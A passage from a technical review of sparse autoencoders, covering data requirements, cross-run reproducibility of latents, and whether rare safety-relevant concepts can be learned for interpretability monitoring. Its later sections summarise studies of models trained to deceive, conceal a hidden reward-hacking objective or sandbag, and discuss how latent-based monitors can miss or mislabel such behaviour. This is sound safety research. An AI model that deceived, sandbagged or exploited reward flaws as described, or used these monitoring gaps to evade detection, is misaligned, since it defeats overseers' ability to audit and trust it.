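An SAE can reach the plateau without having learned any rare features, because each feature counts towards the loss in proportion to its frequency, as in the model by Michaud and colleagues. Suppose that 32 features of equal strength z are active on each token, in nearly perpendicular directions, so that the total variance is about 32z². A feature that is active on one token in a hundred million contributes 10^(−8) × z². Its share of the variance is

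10^(−8) / 32 ≈ 3 × 10^(−10)

Learning this feature perfectly would raise explained variance from 72% to 72.00000003%. A dictionary could miss about 16 million such features before explained variance fell by the half a percentage point that Koriagin and colleagues allow.

In practice, the score would probably change even less. It is the explained variance on one million held-out tokens, and a feature this rare has a 99% chance of being active on none of them.

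Repeated passes over the same data make the shortage even harder to notice. If tokens are independent, a stored set of 160 million activations contains 1.6 examples of the feature on average, with a 20% chance of containing none. A set of 1.28 billion contains about 13. Eight passes over the smaller set also give the optimiser about 13 examples, but these are repeats of the same one or two activations, so the interference from their contexts never averages out. By the earlier averaging calculation, estimating the feature's direction to within 0.1 takes about 3,100 separate occurrences when 32 features are active. That requires 310 billion tokens, about 1,900 times the number at which explained variance levelled off.

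The rule of 1,220 activations per latent has the same form as the rule n = KN from the Claude survey, where K is the number of examples per feature. But it comes from a score that common features dominate, so it should not be read as the number of examples an SAE needs to learn a feature. With 32 latents active per token, the average latent fires about 39,000 times in a stored set with 1,220 activations per latent.

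Explained variance can also be misleading about features that are not especially rare. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance in the artificial data with unequal feature frequencies, which is close to the best Llama result. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

The problem is worse when a few very large values dominate the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes models in which up to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. An SAE can then explain 99.96% of the total variance while missing a third of the variance outside that direction. A plateau in such a model might mean only that the SAE has learned the dominant direction. Koriagin and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length before training, which limits the influence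 of a few very large ones.

Variance is an imperfect guide to importance, even for common directions. Braun and colleagues found a common direction in GPT-2 small that a standard SAE reproduced faithfully, although replacing its values with those from other text hardly changed the model's output. Conversely, a rare feature could determine what the model does on the one token in a hundred million where it is active, yet account for only three parts in ten billion of the variance.

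## Whether more data makes the learned features reproducible

Two SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well and still contain different latents. A latent that doesn't reappear in another training run may reflect only the first run's random initialization, so it is weak evidence about the language model. More data makes latents more reproducible up to a point, but two SAEs trained on the same 8 billion activations still shared fewer than half of their latents.

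### How researchers match latents

The latents of an SAE come in no particular order, so researchers have to pair them up before they can compare two dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, computed the cosine similarity between every latent in one SAE and every latent in the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner both times and both cosines are at least 0.7.

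Unrelated directions in a few thousand dimensions almost never reach a cosine of 0.7, so chance matches are not a concern. But the threshold is lenient compared with the recovery theorems, where a typical target was 0.995. If two SAEs make independent errors, the cosine between their latents is roughly the product of each latent's cosine with the true direction, so two latents can match at 0.7 when each is 33 degrees from the true direction.

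How reproducible features appear can depend heavily on the measure used. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), only 1% of latents had a partner in another run with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, but about 30% had a partner whose activations correlated with theirs at that level. Latents can evidently fire on similar tokens while their decoder directions differ considerably. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, instead reported an average cosine, which was 0.80 between TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations. Many latents could still lack a close match despite that average.

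### Match rates at different amounts of data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh and colleagues matched SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations against a reference trained on 500 million. In the table, "same partner" means that the encoder and decoder pairings agree, regardless of their cosine similarities. "Shared" also requires both cosines to be at least 0.7.

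| Model and SAE type | Same partner, 5M | Same partner, 50M | Shared, 5M | Shared, 25M | Shared, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 66.6% | 83.5% | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 76.2% | 85.3% | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 66.1% | 84.7% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 69.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 47.2% | 69.4% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
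| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 73.9% | 79.9% | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Having the same partner is, by itself, weak evidence that two latents represent the same feature. In one Gemma pair with a cosine of around 0.5, the latent from the small run responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a cosine above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives.

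The proportion of latents shared with the reference rises at every step and has not levelled off at 50 million activations. Explained variance, which measures reconstruction, did level off in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, at about 20 million unique activations for a dictionary of 16,384 latents. At 25 million activations, the Gemma BatchTopK SAE shared only a sixth of its latents with the reference.

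A shortage of examples can't explain most of the mismatch at 5 million activations. With 80 active latents per token, the average latent fires about 24,000 times in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and about 6,000 times in one of 65,536. By the earlier averaging calculation, fewer than 100 occurrences would be enough for a cosine of 0.7 with a well-trained reference.

Too little training is a more likely cause. The 5-million-activation run by Ghosh and colleagues may have had only about 2,400 updates, less than half of the 5,000 over which the sparsity penalty warms up in the ReLU SAEs. If so, the rise from 2.2% to 28.9% may come mainly from longer training rather than more varied data. Training on the same 5 million activations for as many updates as the reference would distinguish between the two explanations.

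The match rates may also be too high. In two of the three example pairs the paper lists, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries. If the runs had started from independent random weights, each such coincidence would have had at most a one in 16,384 chance, so they probably started from the same weights. An SAE trained from different initial weights might match the reference less well.

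In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, each from a different start. They compared the SAEs at six points between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. They called a latent stable if both other SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own, and unstable if neither did. With k = 64, the stable share of the latents they could classify rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at 1 billion. Counting all latents, 64% were stable at 1 billion. Matched latents also activated similarly on held-out text, with a median correlation of 0.90.

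With k = 256, stability stayed near zero throughout, and only 3% of latents were stable after a billion tokens. Pythia-70m has d = 512, so this is the largest k at which random directions guarantee a unique code for every noiseless activation. A dictionary this close to the limit has many nearly equivalent alternatives that more text does not remove.

The longest series is in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which varied the data used to train dictionaries on GPT-2 activations from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of latents that almost never reappeared in other runs fell early and then levelled off at about 8%. The share that almost always reappeared was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but increasingly slowly.

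### Two runs on the same data

The proof by Ghosh and colleagues that, with unlimited data, a fixed share of the activations yields the same features as all of them rests on four conditions:

- Both runs use the same architecture, preprocessing and loss.
- The average loss on the training activations approaches the average over the whole distribution, for all possible SAEs at once.
- Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss possible on its own data.
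- Only one set of directions, apart from their order, achieves the lowest loss on the whole distribution.

The researcher can give the two runs the same setup, and more data brings the training loss closer to the loss on the whole distribution. But data alone cannot make the optimiser find the best solution, or make that solution unique if the loss allows several. The recovery theorems assume this uniqueness, which is called identifiability.

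Paulo and Belrose tested these two requirements by holding the data fixed. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP (a feedforward block) of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Since the data were identical, either training had missed the best dictionary or several dictionaries were about equally good. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the SAE loss.

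On Pythia-160M, two SAEs that were each trained on 8 billion activations shared 42% of their latents, which gives a rough ceiling for the data experiment. The BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million activations shared 14.9% of its latents with the reference. So well over half of the remaining 85% would probably not have matched with any amount of data. The comparison is loose, because the SAEs differ in type and read from different places in the model, and runs with the same starting weights may have a higher ceiling.

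Larger dictionaries are usually less reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they added latents or raised k, and rose with training time. They conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger. Gerasimov and colleagues got less uniform results when they went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. The share of latents that almost never reappeared rose from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M, but fell from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2.

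Some of the decline with size could still come from too little data. Paulo and Belrose kept the number of tokens fixed as the dictionary grew, so their larger dictionaries had fewer tokens per latent. Nobody has yet reported training dictionaries of different sizes until agreement between runs stopped improving, then comparing the agreement each size reached.

The type of SAE has a large effect on reproducibility at any data budget. In GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of latents in a ReLU SAE reappeared in almost every run, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE at about the same L0. The ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%). These results are consistent with the gap Ghosh and colleagues found between the two types.

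The starting weights may matter so much because an SAE can score well while its latents stay close to them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs for Gemma-2-2B whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions throughout 500 million tokens of training. A JumpReLU SAE explained 79% of the variance with this restriction and 85% without it. A BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability with the restriction and 0.90 without it. If near-random directions do almost as well, the loss does little to make separate runs agree.

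### Whether irreproducible latents matter

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that losing the latents that fail to reappear matters less than one might think from the low match rates. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and on a billion tokens, and estimated that a latent has a similar counterpart in another run about 75% of the time on average. This is much higher than the shares Paulo and Belrose reported, partly because the estimate ignores the encoder. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

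Unstable latents, which almost never reappeared, fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, which almost always reappeared. Even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for this difference in frequency, the unstable ones had a much smaller effect on reconstruction, measured by explained variance, and on GPT-2's predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents often mentioned fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while descriptions of stable ones more often mentioned phrases and grammatical constructions.

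However, the unstable latents were not random noise. Together, they occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and these dimensions were largely the same in every run. The runs differed in how they divided this region of activation space among latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in one plane. The SAEs reliably found the other 80. They also recovered the plane, but the 20 features in it had only about a 25% chance of reappearing from one run to the next. The unstable latents here stood in for real features that the SAEs could not pick out individually. The researchers say this is one way instability can arise, and that it need not explain every unstable latent in a language model.

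These experiments provide very little evidence about rare features, so they don't show that irreproducible latents can be ignored. A latent that fires on 0.18% of tokens fires 1.8 million times in a billion tokens. A feature active on one token in ten million is about 18,000 times rarer, and a dictionary of 16,384 latents is very unlikely to have a latent for it. The test of importance also averages over ordinary text, so rare features barely affect its result.

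Within the range that researchers have tested, a latent's rarity only weakly predicts whether it reappears in other runs. Paulo and Belrose found that the least frequent latents tended to be missing from all other runs, but many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones. Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from measurements on a single SAE. Firing frequency scored 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single predictor, at 0.82, was how close a latent's ten nearest neighbours were. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to reappear, although the researchers had expected every run to find the isolated directions. Their test excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, or about once in 13,000.

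### Near-perfect reconstruction without the true features

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports the most extreme case so far of SAEs that reconstruct their data very well but learn the wrong directions. The experiment follows a design from a research agenda by Lionel Levine and is meant to map when SAEs recover true features and when they merge them. The artificial data has 256 features in 64 dimensions, with about eight active at a time. In some settings, features come in pairs, and one feature in each pair can be active only when the other is.

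Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, 20 from different random starts in each of ten settings. Recovery required every true feature to have its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. No SAE achieved this, and none merged two features by the study's definition. In total, the SAEs matched individual features in 215 of 51,200 opportunities. The typical feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7. Yet the reported losses imply that the SAEs explained more than 99.8% of the variance. Their codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones, so the penalty had not produced the intended sparsity.

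Neither too little data nor too little training seems to explain the lack of recoveries. Each SAE trained on 262,144 samples, in which an ordinary feature occurs about 8,000 times, and the counting argument requires only about 300 samples in total. Doubling the number of updates in the best setting with 256 latents raised the typical cosine from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained in small batches as is usual, also produced no recoveries, although a third of them had too few latents for recovery.

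Other SAEs have succeeded on data that look at least as hard. In the artificial data from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 3,200 features share 100 dimensions and about 20 are active at once. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Song and colleagues used a much smaller problem, with 16 features in eight dimensions, three active at a time, and 50,000 samples. The average cosine similarity with the true features was 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for standard ones. The uniqueness theorem they cite assumes a special set of 940,800 samples in this case, far more than TopK needed.

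This suggests that the 200 failures reflect a problem with one type of SAE, and perhaps with its penalty settings, more than with SAEs in general. Plascencia tested a plain ReLU design without the usual measures against dead latents, on a single set of true directions, and never varied the number of samples. In both successful tests, the researchers set k to the true number of active features, or the average number, which nobody knows for a language model. Success also depended on feature frequency, since TopK's recovery in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* fell to 43% when some features were more common than others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that such results hold only for the data generator used.

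### Reproducible latents can still be wrong

Reproducibility depends partly on what the language model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that very few latents reappeared between runs, though automated interpretability scores for the same SAEs could still be high. Checking reproducibility can therefore identify a meaningless dictionary even when its latents have readable descriptions.

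Song and colleagues propose using agreement between runs as a proxy for recovery of the true features. In their small artificial problem, agreement and recovery rose together during training and ended at similar values. TopK SAEs agreed with one another more than standard SAEs did on the artificial data, but Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found ReLU SAEs more reproducible on real language model activations. ReLU SAEs may recover the true features better on real activations, or they may agree for some other reason.

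Separate runs could learn the same wrong features. Absorption, where a general latent fails to fire on special cases, and hedging, where a latent tilts towards a correlated feature, both lower the training loss, so training favours them in every run. In the hedging example with a single latent and two features, every successful run would learn the same direction, 13 degrees from the true one.

These studies of random starts gave every run the same data, which creates a further problem for rare features. Suppose a feature occurs 40 times and each SAE learns the average of those 40 activations. With k = 80, the learned direction has a cosine of only 0.58 with the true one, but two runs on the same data would agree perfectly. If the runs used separate texts with 40 occurrences each, the cosine between their learned directions would be about 0.34, and the match would fail. To find out whether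 a rare latent had enough examples, a researcher therefore has to change the text as well as the random start.

A latent that doesn't reappear in another SAE may still represent something real. Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its closest counterpart in the other SAE was nearly unrelated. When they compared nine SAEs instead of two, the share of latents that appeared in only one dictionary fell from 58% to about 35%. So a concept that has no latent in one dictionary may have one in another, even if both were trained on the same text.

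## Whether rare safety-relevant concepts can be learned from ordinary text

Ordinary text contains a great deal about lying, manipulation and hostile machines, and SAEs trained on it have latents for all three. But the text may contain no example of the model under study lying to a user. Most of the safety-relevant latents researchers have found so far represent concepts that were probably common in the SAE's training data, so they are weak evidence that SAEs can learn rare ones.

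### Five conditions for a usable latent

A dictionary will have a usable latent of its own for a concept only if all of the following hold:

- The concept occurs in the SAE's training text.
- The model represents the concept there, along a direction separate from those of related concepts.
- The concept occurs often enough, and in enough different contexts, for the SAE to learn that direction.
- The dictionary has room for the concept alongside more common ones.
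- Someone can recognise the latent among thousands or millions of others.

More text of the same kind mainly provides more examples of rare concepts. It cannot provide examples of a behaviour that such text never contains, and it does not change what the model represents.

A model may start to use a representation only at a certain stage of its training. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* applied a public SAE to a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be deceptive. After a strict statistical correction, 43 latents behaved differently when the model concealed something than when it confessed. Averaging over whole conversations instead of only the model's answers hid the difference. Some of the 43 reflected language patterns the model already had, while others became associated with concealment through the deceptive training. A follow-up, *When Are Concealment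 Features Learned*, found that the latents for deflecting questions appeared only after training against hostile questioning, so examining an earlier version of the model would not have revealed them, however much text the SAE had seen.

A latent's label can be a poor guide to what it detects, because researchers usually name latents after the passages that activate them most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own scoring, the typical token that activates the Golden Gate Bridge latent has nothing to do with the bridge. This matters more for rare concepts. Suppose a behaviour occupies one token in ten million and its latent fires on one token in 100,000. Even if the latent catches every case, only 1% of its activations are correct. Raising the activation threshold would remove many false alarms but could also miss real cases.

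Automated searches can discard the right latent too. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding hidden behaviours, gives an AI auditor a filtered list of the latents active in Llama 3.3 70B on 50 prompts. The filter keeps the 50 strongest latents at each token, then uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to remove those that seem merely syntactic and to drop tokens whose latents share no clear theme. These steps make the list manageable, but any of them could remove a weakly active latent with a misleading description.

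### Text about deception and a model that deceives

Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different things. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has latents for people fooling others, for institutions misleading the public, and for biding one's time while hiding one's strength. The text that activates the last one most strongly is mostly dialogue about revenge and war. These latents show that Claude has learned what deception is, which is unsurprising for a model trained on many stories of betrayal.

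A latent learned from text about deception can detect Claude's own deception only if Claude uses the same direction when it deceives as when it reads about deceiving. Some evidence suggests that models reuse directions in this way. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for security vulnerabilities that activates both on discussions of them and on code that contains them. They hoped that an SAE trained on abstract discussion of a danger would therefore also detect concrete cases.

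Claude's representation of itself is a closer parallel. The SAE's training text had no assistant dialogues, but the SAE still learned a latent for speakers and assistants from text such as interviews and chats with game characters. That latent also fires on Claude's conversations. When the researchers set the latent to a strongly negative value, Claude answered "Who are you?" by calling itself a person.

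The relevant latent may not be the one a researcher would expect, though. In one test, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed to have forgotten it, which a model of this type cannot do. They noticed that a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they set this latent to twice its usual maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. A monitor that tracked only latents labelled "deception" might have missed this case.

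Such a monitor could also raise false alarms. A latent for dangerous AI might be active because Claude is explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless. Steering experiments, in which researchers force a latent to be active, show that the latent can cause a behaviour, but not that it is active whenever the behaviour occurs. Testing the second claim requires known cases of the model deceiving someone, which ordinary text lacks.

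*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) used labelled examples of several kinds of lie to compare deception detectors trained on SAE latents with detectors trained on raw activations from Gemma-2-27B. The detectors trained on latents mostly did as well or slightly worse. As a group, the latents therefore preserve information needed to detect deception. The result does not show that any single latent represents lying, because a detector can combine many latents.

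### How many episodes a corpus contains

Suppose a model misleads its user in one conversation in a million. Each conversation is 1,000 tokens long, and the deceptive part lasts 100 tokens. The frequency of the behaviour is then

p = 100 / (1,000,000 × 1,000) = one in ten million

This is not too rare to matter, because a company whose model holds a billion conversations would have about a thousand such episodes.

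A corpus of 1.28 billion activations, the largest that Koriagin and colleagues used, would contain about 128 of the deceptive tokens on average. Because these tokens occur together in episodes and the corpus holds only 1.28 million conversations, it would contain one or two episodes on average, with a 28% chance of containing none. If the tokens occurred independently, the SAE's training data would almost certainly include some. A corpus of 40 billion activations, as in the GPT-4 run, would contain about 40 episodes and 4,000 deceptive tokens.

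If tokens from one document have a correlation of 0.3, the illustrative value used earlier, the 100 tokens in an episode provide about as much information as three independent tokens. The table shows the results of the averaging calculation for both corpora with k = 80.

| Activations | Episodes | Deceptive tokens | Equivalent independent tokens | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
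| 1.28 billion | 1.3 | 128 | 4 | 0.22 |
| 40 billion | 40 | 4,000 | 130 | 0.79 |

Reducing the error to 0.1, for a cosine of about 0.995, would take around 2,400 episodes, or 2.4 trillion tokens.

The AuxK loss, which retrains latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens, is also more likely to pull a rare latent away from its concept when the concept appears in episodes. In this example, deceptive tokens arrive about 100 at a time, with a billion tokens between episodes. Unless the researchers shuffle activations across much of the corpus, a latent for deception would count as dead nearly all the time.

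The dictionary would also have to be very large. The rule from the Claude 3 Sonnet survey gives a concept this rare an even chance of getting a latent in a dictionary with about 10 million alive latents. The largest dictionary in the survey had 12 million. However, the survey covered names, which are probably spread over more documents than the tokens of a few long episodes.

These figures all assume that the corpus consists of the model's own conversations. This behaviour might never occur in web text, in which case a corpus a thousand times larger would only add more text about deception by others.

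### Adding text on one subject

Changing the corpus can improve coverage. In a September 2024 experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic added synthetic text about biological weapons, which gave the SAE more specific latents for the subject. Without that text, the most relevant latents in the 34-million-latent dictionary responded more broadly to resources for making dangerous or illegal things, including bombs and recreational drugs. With it, the latent most useful for predicting harmful prompts responded to one part of the subject, and another important latent to a different part.

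The added text gave the SAE more examples of the subject. It also made the subject a larger share of the average loss, so a latent for it reduced that loss more. Either effect could have helped, and the experiment does not show which was responsible.

The evidence is qualitative, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like a colleague's informal remarks at a lab meeting. The note gives no count of relevant latents before and after, and no score for either SAE.

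The improvement may also be smaller than it appears. Templeton and colleagues list about seven latents related to biological weapons in their 34-million-latent dictionary for the same model, two of them about engineered viruses. Perhaps these respond mainly to news and policy debates, which would make them poor at recognising harmful requests. Some of the change could be due to chance, since Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on identical data shared fewer than half of their latents. Retraining the SAE without the added text would have shown how much the dictionary changes by chance alone.

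A reader of *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argued that SAEs find the features in their own training data. As an extreme example, the reader had trained an SAE only on chess data, using a model fine-tuned for chess, and all of the SAE's latents were about chess.

Adding text to the training data is a better way to learn features for dangerous knowledge than for deceptive behaviour. A harmful answer about biological weapons is text on that subject, so synthetic text can closely resemble what a monitor needs to catch. Synthetic stories about lying machines would give the SAE more text about deception, but the model may use a different direction when it deceives someone itself. Learning that direction would require transcripts in which the model actually deceives someone.

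### Safety-relevant latents found in practice

Besides the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, two later studies report enough about their SAEs to judge whether the concepts were rare. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked teams to investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a secret objective. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why GPT-4o becomes broadly malicious after training on bad examples from a narrow domain, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice.

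| Source | Latents for | Dictionary size | SAE training data | Rare in that data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Deception, hidden strength, hostile AI | 34 million, 12 million alive | Text like the model's own training data, without assistant dialogues | Mostly not, since stories and online discussions often cover them |
| Marks and colleagues | Flaws in reward models | 1 million | 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text, 0.01% of them planted | No, about one sequence in 10,000 |
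| Wang and colleagues | Toxic and sarcastic characters, deception | 2.1 million | 136 billion tokens of pretraining text | Probably not, since fiction and satire are full of them |

The best candidate for a rare concept in these studies is *Universal Paperclips*, a computer game about an AI that makes paperclips, which has a latent in the largest Claude dictionary. This fits the survey's finding that larger dictionaries have latents for rarer names. A behaviour without a name or typical vocabulary would be much harder to find.

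#### The hidden-objective audit

The model's secret objective in the audit was to get high scores from reward models, which rate answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 fictional flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of them. One team with access to an SAE and the training data found a latent for these flaws in 90 minutes.

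About 450 of the 4.5 million sequences in the SAE's training data were planted documents. If they were of ordinary length, they supplied about one token in 10,000. Based on the Claude survey, that is 100 times the frequency at which a concept would have an even chance of getting a latent in a dictionary of a million latents. If only one sequence in a million had described the flaws, the SAE would have had four or five documents to learn from.

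The audit is better evidence that a latent learned from text about a behaviour can detect the behaviour itself. A latent whose strongest examples discussed reward-model flaws was also active when the model exploited them, for instance by needlessly giving the atomic number of gold. In 100 ordinary chats, it was active on 96% of the markers that open the assistant's turn. But the model had learned its objective partly from these documents, which may have made the connection unusually strong. An ordinary semantic search with no access to the model also found the documents when given the prompt that had led the team to the latent. Semantic search usually failed when it started from an example of the behaviour, so the SAE had a clearer advantage there.

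Adding examples of the model's own behaviour to the SAE's data did not help. During the audit, the teams used SAEs that drew 3.4% of their training data from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues later found, to their surprise, that an SAE trained only on the pretraining text learned better latents for the flaws. They suggest that a small amount of chat data may cause latents for different aspects of the assistant to merge into one general latent. If that is right, adding a few transcripts could make a rare behaviour of the assistant harder to isolate.

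#### Misaligned characters in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on activations from GPT-4o before its chat training. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents whose activity increased most after fine-tuning on bad advice. The most effective one, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, fires on web text quoting morally questionable characters. Its increase in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their main comparison. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, a level at which their tests detected no misalignment.

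Another latent, found in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding problems, fires on conversations in which one character deceives another. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o more deceptive in tests involving tools. So latents learned from text about other people can represent something the model uses in its own behaviour.

This dictionary had plenty of data for its size, about 65,000 tokens per latent, compared with 2,500 for the earlier GPT-4 dictionary. A concept that appears on one token in 2.1 million, roughly the threshold suggested by the Claude survey, would occur 65,000 times. If a corpus this large consisted of the model's conversations, the one-in-ten-million deception from the earlier example would still appear on 13,600 tokens. It would probably not get a latent, though, because its frequency is only about a fifth of the threshold.

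Wang and colleagues also had an easier task than an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour, because they already knew what the misaligned models did and had prompts that reliably brought it out. The toxic persona latent was not very active in models that gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on human-written data, although the researchers think those answers had a different cause.

#### Deliberate underperformance

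Searches for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, have mostly found more general latents. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examined models deliberately trained to hide their abilities. In one based on Llama 3.3 70B, a latent for the assistant admitting that its information may be wrong was much more active on evaluations than in ordinary chats. Other suspicious latents concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal. The paper treats these latents as weak evidence of sandbagging, and assistants commonly do all of these things for innocent reasons.

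*Can SAE Steering Reveal Sandbagging* found a more promising label in a public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". However, the label was generated automatically, and the latent might respond mainly to text about con artists or exaggerated job applications. The label alone does not show that Llama uses the latent when it sandbags.

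#### Monitoring newer Claude models

Anthropic has since used SAE latents to examine more capable models. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained an SAE on a version of the model taken from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The SAE has latents for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing. *Section 4b* of the summary describes an automated system that monitored transcripts from post-training using latents for deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training reward), and awareness of being tested.

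This shows that such latents are useful, but not that an SAE can learn them from a few examples. Manipulation and guilt are common themes in ordinary text, and reward hacking may come up often in post-training transcripts. A fair test would be to add a concept to the SAE's training text at several known frequencies, keep everything else unchanged, and check at which frequencies the SAE learns a latent for it.

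How rare a concept is depends heavily on the corpus, as awareness of being tested illustrates. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations of this awareness, so the model had evidently learned to represent it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* uses a different method, which translates activations into written explanations. For 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the explanations indicated that Claude knew it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. An SAE trained on benchmark transcripts would therefore have plenty of examples. Web text has many passages about exams and experiments, but it is unclear how often Claude would represent any of them as a test of itself.

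## Ways to learn rare features from less data

Since a concept's rarity depends on the corpus, the most direct way to learn a rare concept is to train the SAE on text where it is more common. Researchers have also tried selecting activations for variety, giving badly reconstructed ones more weight, and adding latents to a finished dictionary. Only some of these methods reduce the number of examples an SAE needs, while others just reduce the compute needed for training.

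### Retrieving text on one subject

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained specialised SAEs. They started with a small seed set of text on a subject, searched a large corpus for similar text, and continued training an existing general SAE on the results. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens from research papers to find 13.9 million tokens of similar text in OpenWebText. The general SAE had 16,384 latents and used activations from Gemma-2b, a small Google model.

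They compared several ways of searching. BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the seed and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval uses another language model to turn each text into a vector, so it can match texts that express similar ideas in different words. TracIn re-ranks a shortlist from either method by computing, for a candidate text z and the seed z′,

∇L(z) · ∇L(z′)

where ∇L is the gradient of the SAE's loss with respect to its weights. A large positive value means that a training step on the candidate would also lower the loss on the seed.

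All of these methods beat further training on all of OpenWebText, judged by how well Gemma predicted physics text from the SAE's output. Dense retrieval did nearly as well as the versions with TracIn. BM25 on its own did worst, particularly on physics questions written in a different format from the papers. Training repeatedly on the seed improved results on papers but worsened them on the questions, so the SAE had probably learned the papers' format as well as their content.

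To check coverage, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each latent promotes most in the model's output. The latents of the SAE trained on retrieved text covered far more of the rare tokens in physics papers, many of them physics terms. This is evidence about vocabulary more than concepts, because a latent that makes the model more likely to write a word may not detect text about the concept that the word names.

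Retrieval reduces the amount of text to train on, but finding the examples still requires a large corpus. Suppose a concept is active on one token in ten million, and a search keeps 0.1% of the corpus and 90% of the concept's occurrences. The concept is then active on about one token in 11,000 of the retrieved text. If the frequency rule from the Claude 3 Sonnet survey holds for such text, the concept has an even chance of getting a latent in a dictionary with about 11,000 alive latents, rather than the 10 million needed without retrieval. Collecting 7,900 occurrences, enough for an error of 0.1 by the averaging calculation, still requires searching 88 billion tokens, but the language model and the SAE need to process only 88 million of them.

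In the study's best-known experiment, a classifier learned to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses'. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. The researchers removed the SAE latents most responsible for this and measured accuracy on the worst-performing of the four combinations of gender and profession. To make the specialised SAEs, they took general SAEs trained on 2 billion tokens and trained them on another 8 million, which they found by dense retrieval from five example biographies.

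| SAE | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 latents | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, 32,768 latents | 88.5% | 89.5% |
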